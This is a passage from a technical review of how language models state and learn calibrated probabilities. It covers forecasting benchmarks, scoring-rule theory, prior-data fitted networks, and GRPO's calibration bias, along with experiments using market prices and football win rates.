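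When a model fails without reasoning, it may have failed to compute the posterior or only to report it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for the posterior inside Gemma 2 9B on the flight-recommendation task. Before any special training, the model's answers matched a Bayesian assistant's at about the chance rate. Linear probes, which try to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, found almost no trace of the correct posterior. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the simplest explanation is that the model had not computed the posterior.

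Some newer models are better at reporting their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Stating 76% every time would have scored 0.182. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy of 58%.

Forecasts of real events are less consistent. Filbry and colleagues asked models about logically related events, such as whether a film's rating would pass each of two thresholds. A rating can't be more likely to pass the higher threshold than the lower one. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the answers broke such rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to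 one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers, but their probabilities were not consistent across separate chats.

### OpenEstimate

Problems that supply the prior omit much of what makes real questions hard. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and Andreas, 2025) tests whether models have useful priors about the world. Its 178 questions ask for statistics from three datasets: 43 on jobs from Glassdoor, 61 on company finance from PitchBook and 74 on health from NHANES, a US survey. A question might ask for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury is within a certain range. A program chooses up to three such conditions at random and keeps those that shift the average noticeably. The answers can therefore be computed from the data but are unlikely to appear in anything the model has read.

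The model must answer with a probability distribution. It chooses a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and sets the parameters, which should reflect its uncertainty about the average and not the variation between people. The main score for the whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where F(x) is the stated probability that the answer is at most x, and y is the true value:

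CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

A lower CRPS is better, and the score penalizes distributions that are too narrow or too wide. Suppose the true average weight is 88 kg and a model's normal distribution is centered on 85 kg. The CRPS is 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1 kg, 1.8 with 3 kg (which matches the actual error), and 2.7 with 10 kg.

Renda and colleagues divide each model's score by the score of a simple statistical estimate from five random records, such as five patients or five job postings. A ratio below 1 means the model did better.

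| Model | Jobs (Glassdoor) | Company finance (PitchBook) | Health (NHANES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.50 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.56 | 1.13 | 2.76 |

Only one of the 15 ratios is below 1. The better results on PitchBook are probably due partly to the comparison, since company funding varies so much that five companies give a poor estimate of the average.

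The center of o4-mini's distribution was closer to the true value than the five-record estimate for 37% of Glassdoor questions, 51% of PitchBook questions and 74% of NHANES questions. Combining its priors with five records by Bayes' rule gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in every domain. A program performed that update, so the gain shows that the priors contained useful information, even though they were often inaccurate.

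The stated uncertainty was less useful. All the models tended to overestimate, and their confidence was often a poor indicator of their accuracy. If a normal distribution is calibrated, 80% of true values lie within 1.3 standard deviations of its mean. On PitchBook, even for the best models, it took about three standard deviations to cover 80% of true values. Changing the system prompt, the reasoning effort or how the models were asked for the distribution made little difference.

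Related work with newer models also finds that good estimates can come with poor ranges. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had models estimate how often an AI agent succeeds on cybersecurity tests, given the results of other agents. GPT-5.1's estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, but the ranges that the models considered plausible contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the test. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models give better estimates but that additional reasoning doesn't always help, in contrast to its large effect on fully specified problems.

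### What training on posteriors could change

Training on synthetic posteriors should most directly affect how models update on evidence and report probabilities, because the prompt supplies the evidence and the reward depends on the stated probability. Updating will probably improve most in small models and in answers given without reasoning. A model that can already write a correct simulation has less to gain from practicing calculation, but it might still learn to choose better assumptions when a problem doesn't specify them.

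Priors are harder to improve this way, because a puzzle about colored balls or invented proteins contains no information about salaries or blood pressure. Problems based on realistic scenarios might teach a model to better use the facts it already has, or to state wider distributions when it has few.

Zhang and colleagues test for transfer with OpenEstimate, which can partly separate these effects. If training only corrects the width of the model's distributions, the CRPS should improve while their centers stay equally far from the truth. More accurate centers would suggest better priors, but they could also mean that the model had stopped misreading the units. Renda and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B from part of their analysis because it made that mistake.

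## What theory and small networks show about the two targets

In the long run, a posterior target and an outcome target reward the same forecast. They differ in how noisy they make training and in what happens when the trainers' generative model is wrong.

### Why both targets have the same optimum

Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster states q. The expected Brier score, as shown earlier, is

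E[(q − y)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

With squared error and a posterior target, the penalty for a forecast q is (q − p)², where p is the posterior probability. If the target is the outcome instead, the expected penalty is larger by the variance of the outcome. The forecaster can't influence that variance, so q = p minimizes both penalties.

The logarithmic score works the same way. Adding and subtracting log p(y) splits the expected NLL into two parts:

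E[−log q(y)] = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Only the first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on q. The second part is the entropy of the outcome, which remains in the penalty even when the forecast is perfect.

Both identities hold for every q, so they also apply to a model too limited to get every problem right. Its best compromise is the same under either target if the trainers use matching scores. The best compromises can differ if the trainers score posteriors by squared error and outcomes by NLL.

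### How many outcomes one posterior is worth

Consider an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters, one who states 0.7 and one who states 0.9. Their Brier scores are:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Stating 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Difference | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.04 |

The overconfident forecaster does worse by 0.04 on average but gets the better score 70% of the time. The difference in a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the average over n independent outcomes has a standard error of 0.18/√n. The gap of 0.04 equals two standard errors at about 84 outcomes, but the observed gap would still fall below that threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of passing it takes about 170 outcomes. Comparing the forecast with the posterior once gives the gap exactly, as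 (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

Smaller errors are much harder to detect. The general formula for two standard errors is

n = 16 p(1 − p) / (q − p)²

It takes 336 outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who states 0.7 from one who states 0.8, and 1,344 to distinguish the same forecaster from one who states 0.75. The NLL isn't much more efficient, and takes about 65 outcomes to separate 0.9 from 0.7.

These figures assume independent outcomes, but real events are often correlated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a set of questions about US politics whose answers mostly depend on one presidential election. A forecaster who bets everything on one candidate has about an even chance of an excellent score. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, no number of questions can be equivalent to more than ten independent ones, so the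 equivalent of 84 is impossible to reach.

### What the noise does during training

A trainer doesn't have to average out the noise in each question separately, because a model's parameters average over many problems. But the noise still affects training. In a simple example, the only parameter is the forecast itself, which starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards the target at each step. With a posterior target of 0.7, the remaining error is 0.024 after 20 steps and 0.001 after 50. With outcome targets, which are always 0 or 1, the forecast follows the same path on average but keeps fluctuating around 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.105. Steps a tenth as large reduce this to about 0.03, but the forecast takes about ten times as long to approach 0.7.

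Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove a similar result for classifiers. Their subject is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" network assigns. If the teacher's probabilities are exactly right, the student's expected squared distance from the best parameters after t steps is at most

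(1 − αμ)ᵗ × (initial squared distance)

where α is the step size and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from the optimum. With outcomes as targets, the bound has an additional term proportional to α, which remains however long training lasts. The proof needs assumptions about the shape of the loss that large networks don't generally satisfy. In the researchers' synthetic experiment, all the students approached the minimum at the same speed, but only the one with exact probabilities reached it. Menon and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the lower variance also leads to better predictions on new cases, according to *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026).

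Posterior targets remove only part of the noise in training. *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) analyzes the gradient, which determines how an example changes the model's parameters. Gradients vary both because examples differ and because the same example could have had a different outcome. A posterior target averages over the possible outcomes, which removes the second source of variation and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

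Suppose all the true probabilities are about 0.7 and the score is squared error, so the gradient with respect to the forecast q is 2(q − y), where y is the outcome. Randomness in the outcomes then adds 4 × 0.21 = 0.84 to the gradient's variance. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 early in training, they add another 0.36. Posterior targets remove the variance due to outcomes, which is 70% of the total in this case and 99% once the standard deviation of the errors has fallen to 0.05. Their advantage is therefore greatest when the model's forecasts are already close to the true probabilities.

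The two targets also differ when training problems are reused. A model that memorizes the outcomes of 1,000 events, each with probability 0.7, can state 0 or 1 every time and get a perfect Brier score in training. On fresh outcomes for the same events, it would score 0.42, twice the 0.21 it could get by stating 0.7. A model that memorizes the posteriors instead would still state the right probabilities for those events. Trainers who generate new problems at every step avoid memorization with either target.

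Estimated posteriors also contain noise. Morad and colleagues find that noisy probabilities are better targets than outcomes only if the noise is small enough. However, they assume that the noise averages to zero, which is not true of the errors from a wrong generative model.

### When the generative model is wrong

Suppose the trainers assume that half the coins in the bag are biased, as in the earlier example, but only one in ten is. After three heads, their program computes a 0.741 probability of another head, while the real frequency is 0.594. More training on the posterior target brings the model closer to 0.741, where its squared error is 0.0217. If the trainers instead average n real outcomes that follow three heads, the expected squared error is 0.241/n. Averaging 12 real outcomes therefore gives a lower expected squared error than training to match the computed posterior, no matter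 how many computed posteriors they use.

The outcomes have to come from the real bag. If the trainers' program also generates the flips, 74.1% of its runs that start with three heads will continue with heads. A model trained on the outcome target then learns the same error, with more noise. An experiment that takes both targets from one generator can therefore measure the harm from noisy outcomes, but not the benefit of real ones.

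Some mistakes in a prior matter less as evidence accumulates. After 20 flips with 16 heads, the trainers' answer is 0.794 and the correct answer is 0.752. After 40 flips with 32 heads, the two differ by only 0.001. The expected extra NLL from this mistake, summed over any number of flips of one coin, is at most 0.37, the divergence between the real mix of coins and the assumed one.

Leaving out a possibility is worse. Suppose the real bag also contains a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, and 500 flips of it give 325 heads. The trainers' program includes only coins with rates of 50% and 80%, and 50% fits these flips slightly better. The program therefore assigns a 99.95% probability to the fair coin and forecasts heads with probability 0.50. More flips would increase the probability it assigns to the wrong coin.

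A general bound in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) covers both kinds of mistake. One term is the divergence between the right and the wrong prior, divided by the number of observations, so it shrinks with more evidence. Another measures how far the truth is from anything the assumed model can express, and it need not shrink. An intermediate case appears in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), which considers data in which some people's results are missing. If the prior treats strong selection bias as very unlikely, the posterior can keep underestimating the bias for a long time, even when the real data contain a lot of it.

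### Networks that never receive a posterior

For many generative models, a program can easily produce problems and outcomes but can't compute the posterior. The identity for the logarithmic score means that outcomes are enough for training. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) used this fact in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* to develop prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained from random parameters. At each training step, a program draws a task, such as a random curve, from the prior and then draws a dataset D from that task. The program hides one value, y, and the network predicts a probability distribution for y from its position x and the rest of the data. The loss is the NLL of y under that distribution.

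Each loss involves a single outcome. Averaged over all the datasets that the prior can generate, however, the loss is

E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))] + constant

Here p(· | x, D) is the posterior predictive distribution, the probability of each possible value of y given x and the data D. The loss is lowest when the network reproduces this distribution.

The bag of coins shows why this works. Of a million generated runs, about 318,500 start with three heads, and about 236,000 of those continue with another head. A network that receives only the first three flips can't tell which of these runs will continue with heads, so it gets the lowest average loss by outputting the fraction that do, 0.741. This is also the probability given by Bayes' rule. The program has to draw a coin for each run, but it never has to compute how likely that coin is given the flips.

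When the answer is a number, a PFN divides the possible values into bins and gives each bin a probability. Müller and colleagues compared these distributions with exact ones for Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves whose posterior has an exact formula. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and it became more accurate with more training datasets. When the smoothness of the curves was also unknown, no exact formula existed. In that case, the PFN had a lower NLL on data from the prior than an advanced MCMC method and ran at least 1,000 times faster. Since the exact posterior has the lowest possible expected NLL on such data, the PFN was closer to it on average than the MCMC method was.

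A transformer could produce such answers by carrying out a standard calculation. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct one in which each layer performs a step of an iterative method for finding a Gaussian process's mean and variance. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, though not that training finds them. In a test on house prices in Sacramento, a trained PFN closely tracked a Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby observations, where a forecast depends most on the prior.

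Even when a training target has the right optimum, a network may not reach it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested networks on a hidden state that moves at random among five values and produces a random symbol at each step. The network must track how likely each value is. Over 20 steps, the length used in training, a transformer with 2.7 million parameters differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.000075 bits. Over 50 steps, the difference was 0.029 bits, which is still small but almost 400 times larger. In a separate comparison of architectures on this task, the error was 0.05 bits for a transformer and 0.41 bits for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

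Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) found in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* that transformers can fail too. In their task, a hidden rule pairs each of 16 input symbols with a different output symbol. The rule is equally likely to be a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same number of places, or a random one-to-one mapping. The first example fits exactly one rotation. The second is certain to fit that same rotation if the rule is a rotation, and has a 1-in-15 chance of fitting it otherwise. If it fits, the probability that the rule is a rotation rises from 1/2 to 15/16.

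A small transformer learned this inference when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. When the symbols' order changed in every sequence and the prompt began with the new order, the error was 1.28 bits. A network 112 times as large also failed. Relabeling the symbols doesn't change the Bayesian answer, so the failure came from a limit on what the network could learn to compute.

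### From synthetic tables to real ones

In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a PFN to classify rows in tables of real data. Their prior generates tables from random causal models and random neural networks, and favors simple ones. Given up to 1,000 rows with known classes, TabPFN outputs the probability of each class for a new row. On 18 real datasets it clearly outperformed boosted trees, a standard method for tables, and in less than a second it matched automated systems that were given an hour. No formula gives the exact posterior for this prior, so these results show that the predictions are useful but not how close they are to exact Bayesian predictions.

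Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) extends the approach to tables with up to a million rows, still pretraining only on synthetic data. On a standard benchmark, a single pass through the network outperformed all other models, including ones tuned for each dataset. The software also offers temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme to improve calibration. Temperature scaling would be unnecessary if the network matched the posterior exactly and its prior fitted the user's data.

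The choice of prior strongly affected calibration in Müller and colleagues' tests. They gave two PFNs 30 labeled rows from each of 20 real datasets. The expected calibration error was 0.025 with a prior of random neural networks and 0.067 with a prior of Gaussian processes. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.066. The researchers had tuned the neural-network prior on six other real datasets, so the better result depended partly on real outcomes even though the PFN was trained on synthetic data.

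Success on real tables also doesn't prove that the tables resemble samples from the prior. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) explains PFNs without Bayes' rule, as flexible predictors tuned in advance on synthetic data. As a PFN receives more data, its predictions depend less on any single row, which reduces random error. Systematic error disappears only if the predictions also come to depend mainly on rows similar to the new case, and the transformer design studied in the paper doesn't ensure this.

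### A language model that has never seen language

*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) reports the broadest test of the idea so far. It trains the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), which has 300 million parameters, on 150 billion bytes of synthetic sequences. Each sequence comes from a new random program that updates a network of 8 to 32 hidden quantities at every step and turns some of them into a byte. PFLM learns only to predict the next byte, so the best strategy is to infer from the earlier bytes what kind of program is producing the sequence.

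The researchers then gave PFLM Wikipedia articles in six languages without changing its parameters. After a million bytes of context, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with eight for a predictor that gives every byte equal probability. It also compressed source code to 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a strong general-purpose compressor. On the binary digits of π, it kept giving 0 and 1 equal odds and so needed one bit per digit. The digits aren't random, but equal odds are a sensible forecast for anyone who can't identify the rule that generates them.

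PFLM gives weaker evidence about exact inference than the Gaussian process experiments. Nobody can compute its exact posterior, because that would require averaging over every program the prior can generate. The comparison with PPMd shows that PFLM predicts well, but not how far its predictions are from the best possible ones under its prior. The researchers also chose the prior's settings based on how well the trained models predicted natural language, so real text influenced the prior even though PFLM never trained on any.

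### From millions of examples to hundreds

These results don't show that a pretrained language model would learn the same skill from a small training set. The small networks were trained on millions of examples. Hollmann and colleagues used 9.2 million synthetic tables, and *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports about 130 million for TabPFN, presumably for a later version. The transformer that tracked a hidden state was trained on 6.4 million sequences. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' training set for language models contained 700 tables.

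Unlike a network with random parameters, a language model can already read the problem and do some arithmetic, but it also brings habits from pretraining. Pretraining uses outcomes too, with the next word as the outcome, so the same identity applies. But it teaches the model how often words appear in written text, which needn't match how often events happen. Brief further training may change these habits only on prompts that resemble the new examples.

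In Dalal and colleagues' task, frontier language models updated in the right direction, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of the small network trained on it. The researchers treat this ratio as rough because they could see only the models' five most likely next words and took few samples. The gap suggests that broad pretraining doesn't by itself produce the precision of a specialized network.

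The guarantee also covers only the problems that the generator produces. A PFN's training and test problems usually come from the same prior, and Agarwal and colleagues' transformer made larger errors even when the sequence was just longer. Trainers of language models want training on puzzles to transfer to questions about the world, which are much further from the training problems. Their training methods, such as GRPO, may also not preserve the shared optimum.

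With few examples, posterior targets have a clear theoretical advantage because each one gives the right probability without the noise of an outcome. But they don't make the examples more varied, so they don't prevent shortcuts such as counting active features.

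## Experiments that compare known probabilities with sampled outcomes

Levy tested the theoretical advantage of posterior targets on a small language model, and training on known probabilities worked clearly better than training on sampled outcomes. But part of the difference may have come from a flaw in the training algorithm. Standard GRPO makes forecasters overconfident when the reward depends on chance, and removing a single division from the algorithm eliminates most of this overconfidence.

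### Arithmetic answers as probabilities

Levy selected problems with answers between 25 and 75 from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Levy then treated each answer as the true probability of an imaginary event, so an answer of 60 meant a probability of 60%. The prompt given to the model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, contained only the word problem and formatting instructions, with no indication that chance was involved.

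Levy used GRPO with three different rewards. The first depended on the squared distance between the model's number and the answer itself. For the second, a program replaced each answer with 100 or 0 at random, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with probability 0.6, and the reward depended on the squared distance from the result. The third reward was only for following the answer format. Levy then measured how often the model's number exactly matched the original answer:

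| Reward based on | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The answer itself | 0.75 |
| A random 0 or 100 | 0.65 |
| Format only | 0.675 |

Of the first two runs with random outcomes, one scored near the format-only score and the other near the score for known answers. Levy therefore repeated the training with new random draws. The scores averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.025, and training on known answers scored four standard deviations higher. Levy also concludes that the random outcomes were usually harmful, but the evidence is weaker, because their average is only one standard deviation below the format-only score.

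Noise alone could explain why the model learned nothing from the outcomes. By the formula in the previous section, it takes 384 outcomes to distinguish a forecast of 50% from a correct forecast of 60%. Levy's model had seen 512 problems, with answers spread between 25 and 75. Levy writes that known probabilities make training orders of magnitude faster, but the experiment can't show how much faster, because the models trained on outcomes never caught up.

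The experiment also reveals little about judging uncertainty. A model rewarded for right answers to arithmetic problems is practicing arithmetic, and Qwen could already solve about two thirds of these problems with format training alone, so Levy measured how much random rewards interfere with a skill the model mostly has. The exact-match score also counts 61 as wrong when the answer is 60, although 61 would be an excellent forecast.

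In October 2026, Levy added a note about another problem. All the experiments had used the standard form of GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. Levy had since learned that this division harms calibration and regretted not removing it. Levy wrote that the problem weakens the outcome-based results.

### Twenty categories and two thousand genes

The evidence that changed Levy's mind came from *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025). Its first experiment used 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. A program drew a rate for each category uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew the answers at that rate. The "language model" was a table with an adjustable weight for each combination of category and stated probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the sampled answer. The researchers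 knew the true rates but didn't use them in training.

With standard GRPO, the model's forecasts went to the limits, 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. Rates between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so these forecasts should be wrong by about 0.24 on average, and the measured ECE was 0.239. When Bereket and Leskovec removed only the division by the standard deviation, the ECE fell to 0.002.

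The second experiment used real data and a real language model, Qwen3-4B. The data came from biologists who used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one gene at a time, and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. Bereket and Leskovec grouped these changes into 50 patterns and described each pattern by 15 typical genes. The model had to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern. The effect was strong in half of the examples. The test used genes that were not suppressed in any training example.

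| Algorithm | ECE, categories | ECE, genes | AUROC, categories | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Standard GRPO did worse on this measure too, because forecasts that are all near 1% or 99% no longer separate likely events from very likely ones. Accuracy hardly differed, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", every algorithm was right about 75% of the time on the categories and 67–68% on the genes.

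RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group. Neither RLOO nor PPO divides by the standard deviation. Both use the same noisy outcomes as GRPO, so noise can't be the reason for GRPO's overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping, which limits how much an update can change the model, because very strict clipping made almost no difference on the categories.

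The size of the failure on the genes depends partly on when training stopped. The researchers evaluated standard GRPO after 15 passes through the data, when the other algorithms had their best validation reward. Standard GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier, so the failure would have been smaller if training had stopped sooner.

### How the division rewards overconfidence

Suppose an event has a true probability p of 0.7 and the model states a probability q. Let r(q, 1) be the reward if the event happens and r(q, 0) the reward if it doesn't, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's responses in each case. The true advantage of stating q is then

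A(q) = p [r(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p) [r(q, 0) − μ₀]

Without the division, GRPO's expected advantage for a group of G responses is (G − 1)/G times this value. The factor appears because each response is part of the average it is compared with. It is the same for every response, so it doesn't change which one is best. With the division, Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage is approximately

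(p / σ₁) [r(q, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p) / σ₀) [r(q, 0) − μ₀]

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. If they differ, the two cases no longer have the weights 0.7 and 0.3 that make honest reporting optimal.

Take a group of three responses that state 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with the logarithmic reward. The rewards are −0.511, −0.357 and −0.223 if the event happens, and −0.916, −1.204 and −1.609 if it doesn't. Their standard deviations are 0.118 and 0.284. The table gives each response's advantage in both cases, and the average with weights 0.7 and 0.3:

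| Stated probability | Happens | Doesn't happen | Average | Happens, divided | Doesn't happen, divided | Average, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.147 | +0.327 | −0.005 | −1.25 | +1.15 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.039 | +0.017 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | +0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | +1.19 | −1.29 | +0.45 |

Without the division, the correct forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage, but with it, a forecast of 0.8 has a much higher average advantage than 0.7. Before the division, a forecast of 0.8 gains 0.140 when the event happens and loses 0.366 when it doesn't. The larger loss outweighs the gain on average, even though the event happens more than twice as often as not. The division makes the gain and the loss almost equal, so the gain outweighs the loss on average because it occurs more often.

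A simple approximation shows how far this goes. If the stated probabilities in a group are close together, the reward is nearly a straight line over their range. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the slope of the line and keeps only its direction. With q̄ for the group's average forecast and s for the standard deviation of its forecasts, the advantage is about (q − q̄)/s if the event happens and −(q − q̄)/s if it doesn't. The expected advantage is therefore about

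(2p − 1)(q − q̄) / s

For the forecast of 0.8, this gives 0.49, close to the exact 0.45. The formula doesn't contain the distance between the forecast and the true probability. If p is above one half, higher forecasts always have the advantage, so a model that already states 0.95 for an event with probability 0.7 moves even higher. If p is below one half, forecasts fall towards zero. This pattern matches what happened to the 20 categories.

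The same approximation holds for the Brier score because the slope cancels there too. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they simulated a Brier reward and suspected it affects strictly proper scoring rules in general.

The bias is small at the start of training if the model's forecasts are widely spread. In the researchers' simulation with forecasts spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the rewards varied equally in both cases and the estimated advantages were nearly correct. As the forecasts clustered around the true probability, the division began to favor those that were too extreme. Training can therefore improve a model's forecasts at first and then make them worse.

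*AlphaBet* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger language model, GLM-4.5-Air, on forecasting questions. It compares otherwise identical training runs with and without the division, using either a Brier or a logarithmic reward. With both rewards, the division made the Brier and logarithmic scores progressively worse, while accuracy stayed about the same. Nearly all of the decline was in calibration, and the model could still distinguish likely from unlikely events about as well as before.

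### What changes with a known probability

A reward computed from the true probability avoids this bias. In the example, the reward for stating q is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is −0.632 for 0.6, −0.611 for 0.7 and −0.639 for 0.8. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.42, +1.38 and −0.96. Each stated probability now has one fixed reward, so dividing by the standard deviation scales the whole group by the same positive factor and keeps the rewards in the same order.

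The division still changes how much each problem counts. If the responses state 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, their rewards are almost equal, but the division enlarges the differences until they matter as much as those between 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The protection is also incomplete if the model can't yet distinguish two problems with different posteriors, because the target varies in a way the model can't predict, just as an outcome does. If the trainers estimate a posterior from only a few simulated runs, some of the randomness returns and brings back some of the bias.

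This asymmetry probably affected Levy's comparison. Suppose the correct answer to a word problem is 40%, and 12 of 16 responses say 40% while the other four say 30%. With probability 0.6 the random outcome is 0, and the wrong answer then gets the higher reward. With squared error and no division, the correct answer still has the better average advantage, +0.0025 against −0.0075. With the division, the averages are −0.12 for the correct answer and +0.35 for the wrong one. Standard GRPO would therefore have trained the model to make this mistake, as well as giving it a noisy signal. If the target is the correct answer instead of the random outcome, 40% always gets the highest reward, with or without the division.

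### Market prices

For real events, trainers can approximate the unknown probability with something less noisy than the outcome. Levy tried prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay one dollar if an event happens. A share price of 30 cents means traders collectively give the event about a 30% chance. Even an imperfect price can be a much better target than an outcome. If the true probability is 0.70 and the price is 0.65, the price's squared error is 0.0025. Trainers would have to average 84 outcomes to match that, and most events happen only once.

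Levy used the 512 questions with the most trading and gave the models a short news summary for each, written by another language model. The score is the negative cross-entropy with the market price. Higher is better, but even a model that matched every price exactly would score below 0, because the entropy of the prices remains:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
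| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | |

After less than a day of training, models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices better than the much larger Claude model. Size made no clear difference among the trained models, and Levy suspects that the summaries limited their performance. One summary wrongly suggested that a question about an Israel–Iran ceasefire had resolved to "yes", and a trained model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. When Levy supplied longer summaries, the trained models improved somewhat and Claude improved much more.

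These scores measure agreement with the market, which the training also rewarded. They don't show whether the models predicted the events better. Levy tested on the last 128 questions of the same set but didn't separate them in time from the training questions, so the two groups could concern related news.

A few summaries also revealed the price. Levy found four exact or close matches among the 512 summaries in this experiment and calculated that they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039. That limit applies if the gap is averaged over all 512 questions. If all four had been among the 128 test questions, the limit would be 0.156, which is still smaller than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3.

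Levy had first tried to train on outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models answered 50% to everything, which Levy attributes to noise. This result is hard to compare with the market experiment, because the questions were different and the models had to look up information in old versions of Wikipedia articles. The division doesn't explain the result well, since it should push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) left out the division and trained a well-calibrated 14-billion-parameter model on outcomes alone, so resolved questions can work as a training target.

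### Win rates in American football

Past outcomes can also provide a target if there are enough similar cases to average. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to state the probability that the team with the ball will win an NFL game. The obvious reward, which compares each forecast with the result of the game, failed.

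Football outcomes are even noisier than one would expect from the number of examples, because every play in a game has the same final result (*Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, 2024). If a dataset contains 150 plays from a game that the weaker team won by luck, all 150 labels are misleading in the same direction. A thousand games of 150 plays each provide 150,000 labels but only a thousand independent outcomes.

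Singh and colleagues replaced the result with an empirical win rate, the share of past teams in a similar situation that won. Suppose 200 teams in past games had the ball near midfield with a three-point lead and five minutes left, and 140 of them won. The target for a new play in that situation is 0.70 instead of 0 or 1, with a standard error of about 0.03. The researchers still have to decide which situations count as similar. A narrow definition leaves few games to average, and a broad one mixes teams with different chances of winning. The clinic records in the second section posed the same problem.

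Singh and colleagues also changed which parts of a response the reward affects. Reinforcement learning normally makes every token of a well-rewarded response more likely, including the reasoning before the final number. If a team wins against the odds, training reinforces whatever bad argument led to an overconfident forecast. They found that this training made the model's reasoning incoherent. They tried having the model state a probability without reasoning first, and also tried letting it reason but using a mask to exclude the reasoning tokens from the updates. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a related mask for mathematics problems, with one training signal for the reasoning and another for the stated confidence.

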